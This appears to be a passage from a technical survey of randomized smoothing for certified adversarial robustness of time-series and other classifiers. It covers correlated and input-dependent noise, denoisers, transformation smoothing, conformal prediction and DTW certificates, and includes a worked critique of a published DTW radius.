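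A diagonal Σ applied directly to a time series sets a separate noise level for each time step. This suits aligned recordings in which the class evidence always occurs in the same place. Suppose the evidence lies in 10 of 100 steps, and those steps receive noise with standard deviation 0.25 while the others receive 1. With a gap of 2, the guarantee covers a spike of up to 0.5 in a low-noise step or up to 2 in any other step. If the evidence can occur anywhere in the recording, no fixed set of low-noise steps will work.

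The same methods can produce autocorrelated noise if the developer first converts the series into wave amplitudes with an orthonormal Fourier or cosine transform, which preserves ℓ₂ distances. Adding uncorrelated noise with unequal standard deviations to these amplitudes adds autocorrelated noise to the original series. The base classifier converts each noisy copy back into a time series before labelling it, and the smallest standard deviation still determines the ordinary radius.

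In the belt recording, the developer could use noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 at the heartbeat's frequency and 1 at all others. The best accuracy for detecting the heartbeat would then be over 99.9%, compared with 86.8% under independent noise at σ = 1. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the guarantee would reach 0.95 at the heartbeat's frequency and 3.8 at the others, whereas independent noise at σ = 1 gives a radius of 1.12 in every direction. The largest ball it covers is therefore slightly smaller, but the guarantee extends more than three times as far against perturbations that have no component at the heartbeat's frequency. This calculation assumes the heart rate is known and constant, and no one appears to have tested the method on a trained network.

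### Why noise fitted to each input can void the guarantee

Fitting the noise to each input would remove the need to know the heart rate, but the proof requires the noise distribution around x + δ to be the one around x, shifted by δ. If the noise depends on the input, the distribution around x + δ can have a different centre or shape, and the votes at x no longer bound the votes at x + δ.

This can fail badly in an extreme case. Suppose the base classifier labels a single number by its sign, and the noise generator sets the noise's mean to +10 for positive inputs and −10 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 0.01, essentially every noisy copy is positive, so 100,000 copies appear to certify a radius of 3.8. But at x = −0.01, well within that radius, essentially every copy is negative. The mean set by the generator determines the label before any noise is added, and the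 certificate does not test whether the generator is robust.

Hong and Hong prove their theorem for a fixed mean and variance, so it does not by itself cover a system that runs the noise generator on every input, including altered ones. They also test attacks that alter the input before the noise is added, and report that their method resists these better than ordinary smoothing. This result shows resistance only to the attacks tested, whereas a certificate has to cover every perturbation within the radius.

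Changing only the noise level can also break the proof, and long inputs leave less room for change. The typical length of an independent noise vector is close to σ√T, with little relative variation when T is large. A base classifier could, in the worst case, give the top label only to copies whose noise is shorter than some limit. If σ then rises slightly, most copies cross that limit and the winner changes, even though the input has barely moved. The largest safe increase in σ, before allowing for any perturbation of the input, is:

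| Number of time steps | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann concluded in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that the noise level can vary with the input only within strict limits, which tighten as the number of dimensions grows.

Autocorrelated noise has the same weakness if φ is estimated from each recording to match the noise to that recording's spectrum. For a z-normalised AR(1) signal of 1,000 steps with φ = 0.9, a perturbation of ℓ₂ size about 0.5, less than 2% of the signal's norm, can raise the estimated φ to 0.91. Over 1,000 steps, the noise distributions for φ = 0.90 and φ = 0.91 differ enough that a worst-case base classifier could give the top label to 90% of noisy copies with one and fewer than 20% with the other. Estimating φ once from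 the training set avoids the problem, because an attacker who alters a test recording cannot change the noise distribution.

### Adapting the noise without losing the guarantee

The noise can still vary between inputs if it is constant within each certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) shows this for input-dependent variance. If every point in the region around x receives the same σ as x, the classifier behaves throughout that region as it would with a fixed σ, and the standard proof applies. The same reasoning works for a full covariance matrix.

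One way to meet this condition is to use a second smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise, to choose the first classifier's noise from a short list. The second classifier's certificate gives a radius within which that choice cannot change. The final guarantee covers only perturbations within both classifiers' certified radii, so if the choice of noise is certified to 0.6 and the label to 0.87, the combined radius is 0.6. Either estimate can be wrong, so if each has a failure rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is at most 0.2%.

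Using independent noise to certify the choice of covariance limits the benefit of an ellipsoidal certified region. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same prediction, AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 and σ = 1 can certify it against perturbations up to size 16.6 in the slowest direction. But if the choice of covariance is certified with independent noise at σ = 0.5, that choice holds only up to 1.9 in any direction, and so does the final prediction. The selector would also need autocorrelated noise to keep the larger radius.

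ANCER instead stores the regions it has already certified, so that its certificates stay valid when the noise is fitted to each input. When a new input falls inside a stored region, the system returns that region's label. If a new region would overlap an earlier one with a different label, the system has to shrink the new region. Predictions therefore depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If an attacker's altered recording comes first and receives the wrong label, the system may also return that label for the genuine recording.

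A memory also grows with use. A heart monitor that classifies one window per second would add about 31.5 million regions to its memory in a year and would have to compare each new window with them. A covariance fitted once to the training data needs no memory of this kind.

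## Filtering or denoising after the noise is added

A noise covariance fitted once to the training data still extends the guarantee in some directions by shortening it in others. Another remedy is to keep the independent noise and filter or denoise each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The noise that reaches the classifier may then be smooth and autocorrelated, but the certified region is still a ball, with the same radius in every direction.

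### Why the ordinary guarantee still holds

Let H be the cleaning step, which could be a moving average or a neural network. The system draws η from N(0, σ²I), computes H(x + η) and passes the result to f. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(H(x + η)) = c ).

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any base classifier, including one that cleans its input before labeling it. This combined classifier still receives x plus independent Gaussian noise, so the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and covers changes to the original series. Here p_A comes from votes on the cleaned copies.

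H can be non-linear or randomized, and it can adapt to each noisy copy, for example by estimating the heart rate from the copy and adjusting its filtering to match. The guarantee still holds because this adaptation is part of the base classifier and the noise distribution stays fixed, whereas fitting the noise to each input would void the guarantee. The only restriction is that H must not use the series from before the noise was added, because an attacker could then influence H directly.

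Cleaning a noisy copy cannot add information about the signal, because a cleaning step followed by a classifier is itself a classifier of noisy copies. Cleaning therefore cannot raise the accuracy limit for two known signals. A network with enough noisy training data could learn a useful filter by itself, so a separate filter helps mainly when the classifier has seen only clean recordings or has too little data to learn one.

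### A nine-step moving average

If H is linear, then

H(x + η) = Hx + Hη,

and Hη has covariance σ²HHᵀ. The classifier receives a filtered signal with autocorrelated noise. Suppose H replaces each value by the average of nine neighbouring values, and treats the ends of the series as joined. The noise's standard deviation per step falls threefold, from σ to σ/3. Neighbouring noise values now have a correlation of 0.89, about the same as in AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9.

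In the belt recording, the average leaves the breathing wave at 95% of its original height. The heartbeat's peaks and troughs nearly cancel, which leaves it upside down at 7.5% of its original height. A classifier trained on clean recordings would probably miss the heartbeat.

The effect on one-step changes is just as uneven. At σ = 0.25, averaging raises their overall signal-to-noise ratio from 0.34 to 8.8, but the heartbeat's share of the signal variance in those changes falls from 64% to about 1%. The filter therefore makes one-step changes usable for a classifier that relies on breathing, but not for one that relies on the heartbeat.

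A linear filter scales the signal and the noise at each frequency by the same factor, so the heartbeat's signal-to-noise ratio at its own frequency stays at 2.5 for σ = 1. A classifier trained on the averaged copies could still reach 86.8% accuracy by detecting a tiny, inverted ripple. Averaging would remove a wave with a period of exactly nine steps, and no training could recover it.

The developer could instead average the noise alone and add it to the untouched recording, or average the recording first and then add independent noise. The three arrangements compare as follows at σ = 1, with the last three rows assuming a gap r of 1 from the votes:

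| | Average after adding noise | Add averaged noise to the recording | Average before adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier receives | Hx + Hη | x + Hη | Hx + η |
| Noise deviation per step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Heartbeat height | 7.5% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Best accuracy, heartbeat present or absent | 86.8% | over 99.9% | 53.3% |
| Reach against a constant offset | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach at the heartbeat's frequency | 1 | 0.075 | 13 |
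| Reach at 11 cycles | 1 | 0.010 | 97 |

Averaging the noise before adding it keeps the heartbeat clearly visible but shortens the guarantee at the heartbeat's frequency. Even when all 100,000 copies vote the same way, the guarantee reaches only 0.29 at that frequency and 0.04 at 11 cycles. Averaging after the noise is added gives a guarantee of about 1.1 in every direction with the best classifier, but it degrades the signal.

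### Filtering radio signals

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, tested filters on modulation classification, the task of identifying how a radio signal encodes its data. They used RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 windows with 11 modulation types. Each window has 128 time steps and two channels, and the signals already contain different amounts of background noise.

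Clean signals in this dataset have most of their energy at low frequencies, while perturbations from two common gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, spread over a wider band. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a Butterworth low-pass filter, which progressively weakens higher frequencies. They set its cut-off at frequency index 20, on a scale where 64 is the highest frequency.

On average, the filter kept 64% of the signal's power and 57% of the perturbation's, but this varied between modulation types. For AM-SSB, it kept only about 10% of the signal and half the perturbation. A single low-pass filter is risky when one class carries its information at high frequencies.

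The paper proves a guarantee of radius R for filtering after the noise is added and R/L for filtering before it. Here L is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. For a low-pass filter that leaves the slowest component unchanged and amplifies nothing, L is 1 and the two radii are equal. The R/L formula is conservative, because the proof covers every perturbation δ whose filtered version Hδ has norm less than R. For example, if the filter halves a perturbation at some frequency, the guarantee covers perturbations at that frequency with norm less than 2R.

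Zhang and colleagues report that their combined defence raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.37% for FGSM and 18.21% for PGD. Training on filtered signals without smoothing raised it by about 20% under both attacks, so the filter probably accounts for much of the gain. These figures measure resistance to two attacks, not certified accuracy. An attacker who knows about the filter could put the perturbation at the low frequencies it lets through.

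The certification tests used 10,000 noisy copies and a noise setting of 0.001. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, no certified radius can exceed about 0.003, which is below the attack size of 0.005 that Zhang and colleagues call small. But they also call the setting a variance, in which case the limit would be about 0.1.

The paper's conclusion says that the filtered version has higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. However, its discussion of the certification results says that ordinary smoothing is consistently better than the other models, and that the filtered version beats only adversarial training. The evidence that filtering improves certified accuracy is therefore unclear.

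### Removing directions completely

Reducing the input's dimension before smoothing extends the guarantee in the deleted directions. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors for the directions to keep. The system reduces x to Uᵀx, adds noise there, rebuilds a full-length input and classifies it. The prediction holds whenever

‖Uᵀδ‖ < R.

This region is a ball in the kept directions and is unbounded in the deleted ones. Adding the noise before or after the reduction makes no difference in this case, because Uᵀη is also independent noise with variance σ².

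Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, applied this to images. They kept the principal components, the directions in which the training data varies most. On CIFAR-10 they reduced 3,072 dimensions to 450, and accuracy fell from 87.8% with ordinary smoothing to 85.8%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, keeping 150 dimensions reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 91.4%.

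The median volume of the certified regions on CIFAR-10 grew by a factor of about 10¹²⁰². Growing a region by about 2.5 times in each of the 3,072 dimensions would increase its volume by the same factor. But all of the growth was in the deleted directions. The radii in the kept directions, which set the ordinary certified radius, were similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

The deleted directions can still affect a classifier's output. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected classifier using only low-variance components. These attacks succeeded about as often as attacks that could use every component, when the limit on the change to each pixel was about four times as large. Deleting the low-variance components removes this weakness.

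However, variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest keeping enough components to explain 95% to 99% of the variance. In belt recordings like the one used here, breathing accounts for 95% of the variance and the heartbeat for 5%, so a 95% threshold would delete the heartbeat and a 99% threshold would keep it. The 95% threshold would make the classifier immune to any perturbation at the heartbeat's frequency, but only by leaving it unable to detect a heartbeat.

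### Learned denoisers

A moving average uses no knowledge of the signal. If the signal's power spectrum is known and its waves vary randomly in size and timing, a better linear choice is the Wiener filter. It multiplies each frequency by

SNR / (1 + SNR),

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency. In the belt recording at σ = 1, this keeps breathing at 98% of its height and the heartbeat at 71%, and removes everything else. Only about 3% of the noise variance remains, compared with 11% after the nine-step average. At σ = 4, the same method shrinks the heartbeat to 14% of its height. Minimising the average squared error favours large components, even when a small one determines the label.

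Neural networks can learn more complicated denoising rules. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) placed a learned denoiser in front of an image classifier trained only on clean images. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate denoiser for each noise level.

They compared two objectives for training the denoiser. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean original. The other, the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The stability objective gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it was practical to use it from the start of training. We would expect this from the shrinking heartbeat, because that objective penalises the loss of a faint detail if the label depends on it.

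The second objective needs access to the classifier's gradients. For classifiers available only through an online service, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on other classifiers as stand-ins. On ImageNet, the certified accuracies for the ResNet-50 network were:

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images, no denoiser | 4% | 0% |
| With a denoiser trained on stand-in classifiers | 31% | 12% |
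| With a denoiser trained on the classifier itself | 33% | 14% |
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 52% | 39% |

Salman and colleagues' denoiser greatly improved a classifier that was almost useless under noise, but training the whole classifier on noisy images worked much better. They treat the results of that training as the upper limit for their method.

Later researchers replaced these purpose-built denoisers with diffusion models. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure. The system first adds Gaussian noise to the input. The diffusion model was trained on signals that shrink as the noise grows, so the system rescales the noisy copy to match the corresponding stage of that training. At σ = 0.5, for example, it multiplies the noisy copy by about 0.89. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the output. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*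 still uses this combination of denoiser and classifier as its base classifier.

Running the diffusion model's many denoising steps is slow and lets errors accumulate, so Carlini and colleagues proposed a single step. The output of that step is an estimate of the average clean image consistent with the noisy copy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that the denoised copy equals

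x + σ( z − ẑ ),

where z is the noise that the system added, scaled to variance 1, and ẑ is the model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate remains in the image. In 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew with σ. The classifier therefore receives inputs unlike its training data, a problem called covariate shift.

Training the classifier on denoised copies reduces the problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues went further by adjusting the noise for each training image to produce a denoised copy that the classifier finds especially hard, then training on that copy. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 gives these certified accuracies:

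| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, no denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, no denoiser | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on clean images | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised copies | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
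| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard denoised copies | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The diffusion model did about as well as plain noise training when the classifier was trained on clean images. The large gains came from training the classifier on the denoiser's output. Even then, the best method without a denoiser did better at the two smaller radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 images for their own method, so its 3.8-point lead over ordinary training on denoised copies at radius 1.0 amounts to about 19 images.

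### A denoiser for speech

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied diffusion denoising to a sequential signal, recordings of spoken commands, in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. Their system, AudioPure, denoises the raw sound wave with DiffWave, a diffusion model for audio, then converts the result into a spectrogram, which shows how the sound's frequencies change over time. An ordinary classifier identifies the command from the spectrogram.

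Wu and colleagues report certified accuracy more than 5% above their baselines. They also tested an image diffusion model that cleans the spectrogram instead of the sound wave, and found it less effective against attacks. Such a model requires fixed-width inputs, while recordings vary in length.

When Wu and colleagues applied an existing image-denoising procedure to audio without adjusting it, much noise remained in the output and classification accuracy fell. Part of the cause was the amount of new random noise the procedure adds at each denoising step. Earlier work had found two settings for this amount about equally good on images, but the choice mattered for audio.

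Speech is a favourable case because a pretrained diffusion model was already available. Many time-series tasks, such as CBF, have far less data. A denoiser trained on squared error needs no labels, so a developer could train one on unlabelled recordings from the same sensor. Recordings from a different sensor may have a different spectrum, and a denoiser trained on them could remove the detail that separates the classes.

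### Discarding implausible copies

A system could discard the noisy copies that look unlike real signals, instead of cleaning them, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why the ordinary formula can then fail. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the remaining copies receive the top label. Then 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. The Gaussian proof limits how fast this 9% can change as the input moves, but it doesn't limit the 90%, because the share of copies kept also changes with the input.

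A one-dimensional example from the paper shows the failure. The noise has σ = 1, and the system keeps only noisy values below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At x = −0.1, about 57.6% of the kept values have label 0. Putting that share into the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away.

The simplest correction leaves the predictions alone and counts discarded copies in the total. If s_A and s_B are the shares of all copies that the system keeps and gives the top and runner-up labels, the valid radius is

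(σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B) ).

In the one-dimensional example, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. In the earlier example, with s_A = 0.09 and s_B = 0.01, it gives 0.49σ, compared with 1.28σ when the radius is computed from the shares among kept copies.

Khilji and colleagues also prove a second certificate that uses the shares among kept copies. It requires a proven limit on how widely the kept copies spread, and this limit must hold around other possible inputs as well as x. They tested both certificates on 2,000 CIFAR-10.2 images with σ = 0.25 and a rule that kept about 43% of copies. The numbers of images correctly classified and certified were:

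| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No discarding | 948 | 529 |
| Discarding, with the limit on spread | 892 | 381 |
| Discarding, with discarded copies in the total | 725 | 0 |

Smoothing without discarding certified the most images at both radii. The last row shows zero because only a small share of copies was kept. If s_A cannot exceed 0.43, the radius stays below about 0.42 at the study's confidence level, even when every kept copy receives the same label. The discarding rule measured each copy along a single direction, and Khilji and colleagues chose it because they could prove a limit on the spread. The experiment therefore does not test a filter designed to recognise realistic images.

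Khilji and colleagues also examined AuditVotes, a published method whose image version keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the method's original calculation gives 60.1% certified accuracy. A valid calculation for the same predictions gives 32.0%, and smoothing without discarding any copies gives 39.2%. In a separate test on 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they found 12 whose predictions changed within the radius that the original calculation had certified.

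The ordinary formula remains valid when the set of copies to keep is convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable copies is also acceptable. Several natural rules for time series have this property, such as requiring every value to lie within the sensor's range or limiting the change between neighbouring steps. But a limit on one-step changes is impractical with independent noise. At σ = 0.25, fewer than one noisy copy of the belt recording in a million would stay within a limit of 0.5 at all 100 steps, even though the clean recording never changes by more than about 0.41 in one step.

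Repairing the copies avoids this waste. A system can clip values to the sensor's range or smooth out changes that are too steep, then count every copy in the vote. The repair is part of the base classifier, so the ordinary certificate applies whether or not the set of acceptable series is convex.

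## Noise on time and amplitude, and guarantees in other distances

Filtering can make the noisy copies easier to classify, but the guarantee still covers a ball in ℓ₂ distance. Some harmless changes to a recording are very large in that distance. If the belt recording starts one step (a tenth of a second) late, the series moves by about 2.05, which is more than the largest radius certifiable at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies. A delay of four steps moves it by about 6.6, and doubling the sensor's gain moves it by 10.

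A system can randomize the delay or gain of a recording and certify its predictions against changes in that quantity. It can instead keep the noise on the recorded values and convert the guarantee to a distance that treats a delayed recording as similar to the original.

### Smoothing over one parameter

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for certifying robustness to image transformations. Random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%, and such changes are usually too large for an ℓ₂ certificate to cover.

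Let φ(x, α) be the series after a transformation with parameter α, such as a delay in steps or a change in volume. The smoothed classifier draws random parameters, applies the transformation, and takes a vote:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(φ(x, ε)) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Here σ has the units of the parameter. The standard certificate carries over if applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with the sum of the parameters:

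φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β).

An attack with parameter α then turns every copy φ(x, ε) into φ(x, α + ε). The distribution of parameters shifts by α and keeps its shape, as the distribution of noisy series does in the ordinary proof. The prediction therefore stays the same for every α with |α| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Volume meets this condition on a logarithmic scale, because successive scaling factors multiply and their logarithms add. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) used this property in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* to certify an audio classifier against changes in volume. With α in decibels, the transformation is φ(x, α) = 10^(α/20) x. With σ = 3 dB and p_A = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of up to 7 dB, which multiplies or divides the signal by 2.2. For a z-normalised series of 100 steps, a 7 dB increase is a change of about 12 in ℓ₂ distance. A system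 that z-normalises every recording before classification removes the volume and needs no certificate against it.

Successive constant offsets also add, as do successive drifts of a fixed shape. Combined changes in gain and offset don't simply add, because the second gain rescales the first offset. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, with any two parameters, is the same as applying it once with some parameter γ, which need not be their sum. Gain with offset is resolvable, but its certificate has to account for the rescaling.

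The best noise distribution also depends on the transformation. Blur can only increase, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues found exponential noise better than Gaussian noise for certifying it. A slow sensor blurs a time series in a similar way. If the averaging window is bell-shaped, its variance measures the amount of blur, and the variances of successive blurs add. With two labels and exponential noise of mean m on this variance, the guarantee covers additional blur of up to

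m ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ),

or 1.6m at p_A = 0.9.

### Interpolation breaks the rule for delays

Delays of whole steps add up exactly if the system stores a longer recording and moves the start of its window. These delays may not need smoothing, because the developer can classify every possible window. For example, delays of up to eight steps in either direction give only 17 windows.

A delay of half a step needs values between the recorded ones. Linear interpolation estimates them by averaging neighbours, which slightly flattens the series. Two half-step delays reduce the height of the heartbeat in the belt recording by 14%, while one whole-step delay leaves it unchanged. Because of this flattening, the copies of a delayed recording no longer match the original copies with shifted parameters, so the proof fails.

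Li, Rimanic and colleagues call transformations with this problem differentially resolvable. For these, they certify a sample of parameter values and calculate an upper bound on how far the transformed input can move between them. If the ordinary ℓ₂ radius at each sampled value exceeds that bound, the guarantee covers the whole range. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

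The same approach could cover fractional delays of the belt recording. Small delays move the series by an ℓ₂ distance of about 2.1 per step, so a radius of 0.5 covers about a quarter of a step on either side. Covering delays of up to five steps in either direction would take 21 sampled delays, each with its own vote. With 105 sampled delays, a radius of 0.1 would be enough, which at p_A = 0.9 would reduce the required σ from about 0.4 to about 0.08. The developer can therefore reduce the independent noise by using more computation, but cannot remove it. The failure rates of the separate votes also add up, so each vote needs a stricter confidence level.

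Warping that stretches some parts of a recording and compresses others is harder to certify. It needs many parameters, and when one warp follows another, their parameters generally do not add, because the effect of the second warp depends on where the first has moved each feature.

### Added values need their own noise

A certificate for warping or volume does not protect against added values, because the noisy copies of x are all louder, quieter or delayed versions of x. If an attacker adds 0.01 to a single time step, the noisy copies of the altered series need not match any copy of x. Noise made only of slow waves has the same limitation.

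Adding independent noise after the transformation closes this gap. Take a recording that repeats itself, and delay it by changing the phase of each of its waves. Fractional delays then add exactly, as long as the recording has no wave that reverses at every step. Delaying a perturbation does not increase its ℓ₂ size, and independent noise has the same distribution in every direction. If the random delay has standard deviation σ_s and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction holds for a delay α combined with added values δ whenever

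√( (α/σ_s)² + (‖δ‖/σ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ_s = 5 steps, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the guarantee covers a delay of up to 6.4 steps alone or added values of up to 0.32 alone. It also covers a four-step delay combined with added values of up to 0.25. The base classifier must recognise copies that are both delayed and noisy, so it loses accuracy in every way that it does with independent noise.

### Label sets for an automotive classifier

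*Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combines it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one.

In a simple version of conformal prediction, the developer sets aside 99 labelled recordings and notes the score the model gives each true label. The tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the prediction set for a new recording contains every label that scores at least this much. If the new recording comes from the same source as the 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set therefore contains the true label at least 90% of the time, a property called coverage.

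Perturbed recordings no longer come from the same source, so coverage can fall. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* addresses this by smoothing the score with Gaussian noise, which limits how much a perturbation can change it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation δ cannot push a smoothed score s below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The developer can lower the threshold by the same rule, for example from 0.30 to 0.15 to allow for perturbations half as large as σ. This preserves coverage but adds more labels to each set. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski derived tighter bounds that give smaller sets, and also covered tampering with the calibration data. The threshold calculation also works for a transformation whose parameters add, with |α| in place of ‖δ‖.

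Franco and colleagues tested their method on a time-series classifier from an automotive application, using several types of perturbation specific to time series at different strengths. They report that the smoothed method resisted these perturbations consistently better than standard conformal prediction and kept its classification accuracy high. This comparison shows a benefit over no smoothing, but it does not separate the effect of the transformations from that of smoothing in general.

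They also bounded performance in new domains by calibrating with configuration shifts present in the training data. The bound is only as reliable as the match between those shifts and the shifts in the new domains.

Coverage is also a weaker guarantee than a certified radius. It is an average over many recordings, so the method can meet a 90% target while its sets omit the correct label for most examples of a rare fault. A set containing every label always has full coverage, so a useful evaluation must also report set size.

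*Class-Conditional Robust Conformal Prediction for Structured Perturbations* (Marchante Arjona, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2025) combines conformal prediction with noise shaped to the expected corruption. It confines the noise to particular spectral bands because real corruptions rarely affect all bands equally. Its inputs are multispectral images, where a band is a range of colours, so the method would need adapting to the frequencies of a time series.

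### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping, or DTW, compares two series after finding the best alignment between them. Take two series of five steps:

x = (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) and x′ = (0, 0, 0, 4, 0).

Their ℓ₂ distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. DTW can match the 3 with the 4 and every zero with another zero, so the DTW distance is just the difference in height, which is 1. If both spikes had height 3, the DTW distance would be 0.

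An alignment must match the first steps of the two series with each other, and likewise the last steps. It must use every step and cannot go backwards in time, but it can match one step with several. For each alignment, take the square root of the summed squared differences between matched values. The DTW distance is the smallest result over all alignments. Users usually also set a window w, the largest number of steps allowed between two matched values. Matching each step with its counterpart is always allowed, so the DTW distance is never larger than the ℓ₂ distance.

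The DTW distance between the belt recording and a copy delayed by one step is about 0.55, compared with 2.05 in ℓ₂. The remaining 0.55 comes from the two ends, where the alignment is fixed.

### Converting the ℓ₂ radius

*Fortifying Time Series* presents the first certificate in DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors that score short windows of a series and raise an alarm if a score exceeds a threshold. The smoothed detector adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of a window, denoises each copy and scores it. It then takes a percentile of the scores, by default the median, because anomaly scores have no upper limit and a few extreme values could dominate an average.

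The median exceeds the alarm threshold when more than half of the copies do. By default, percentile smoothing is therefore a majority vote between "anomaly" and "normal", and its ℓ₂ radius r is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The remaining step is to convert r into a DTW radius. Suppose x′ is within DTW distance e of x. Each value of x′ then has a match in x at most w steps away, and the total difference between the matched values is at most e. The matching itself can account for further ℓ₂ distance, because x changes over those w steps. To bound this part, take the largest change in x within w steps of each time step, and let R be the ℓ₂ norm of these changes. The ℓ₂ distance between x and x′ is then at most R + e, so the prediction holds for every DTW distance up to

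e = r − R.

If R is at least r, this method certifies nothing.

*Fortifying Time Series* does the conversion with the Keogh lower bound, a quick underestimate of DTW distance. This bound uses the highest and lowest values of x within w steps of each time point as an upper and a lower envelope, and measures only how far x′ goes outside them.

The conversion adds no protection, because every series that this guarantee covers was already inside the ℓ₂ ball. It only describes part of that ball using a different distance. Unlike a certificate for warping alone, the guarantee also covers values added to the series, because adding δ changes the DTW distance by at most ‖δ‖.

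For a signal that changes quickly, R can be as large as r or larger, which makes the DTW radius zero. In the belt recording, R is about 2.4 for a window of one step and over 6 for a window of four. With 100,000 copies, r cannot exceed 1.9 at σ = 0.5, so the DTW radius is zero for both windows. At σ = 1, r can reach 3.8, so the DTW radius is at most 1.4 for the one-step window and still zero for the four-step window.

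### An error in the published DTW radius

The formula in *Fortifying Time Series* is more generous than r − R. It gives

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest of the individual changes that make up R. The proof looks for the series at ℓ₂ distance r that goes outside the envelope by the smallest amount, and it assumes that this series leaves the envelope at a single time step. Spreading the excess over all steps, in proportion to the changes in x, requires less. The smallest excess is r − R, and the published formula agrees with it only when all the change is at one step.

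A ramp of 50 steps that rises by 0.1 per step shows the difference. With a window of one step and r = 1.05, R is 0.71. The published formula gives a DTW radius of 0.68, but the correct conversion gives 0.34. Advancing the ramp by one step, holding its last value, and raising the whole series by 0.05 produces a new series at DTW distance 0.38 from the original. The published guarantee covers this series, but its ℓ₂ distance is 1.051, just outside the ball of radius 1.05. A detector whose decision boundary lies between ℓ₂ distances 1.05 and 1.051 would change its answer.

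Some of the published radii are also larger than the number of noisy copies allows. The experiments used 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.1%, which limit r to 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The DTW radius cannot exceed r, but the largest published values at that noise level are about 2.3. The radii below are therefore useful for comparing settings but are not valid guarantees.

### Results for anomaly detection

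The experiments covered eight public datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server measurements and credit-card transactions. Most used windows of 50 steps and a DTW window of four. Detection quality is the F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. The scoring counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it, which makes the scores more flattering. For COUTA, one of the three detectors, the results at σ = 0.5 were:

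| Dataset | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Mean DTW radius | Windows with a non-zero radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
| SMD | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78% |
| MSL | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 56% |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 15% |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.070 | 95% |
| UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
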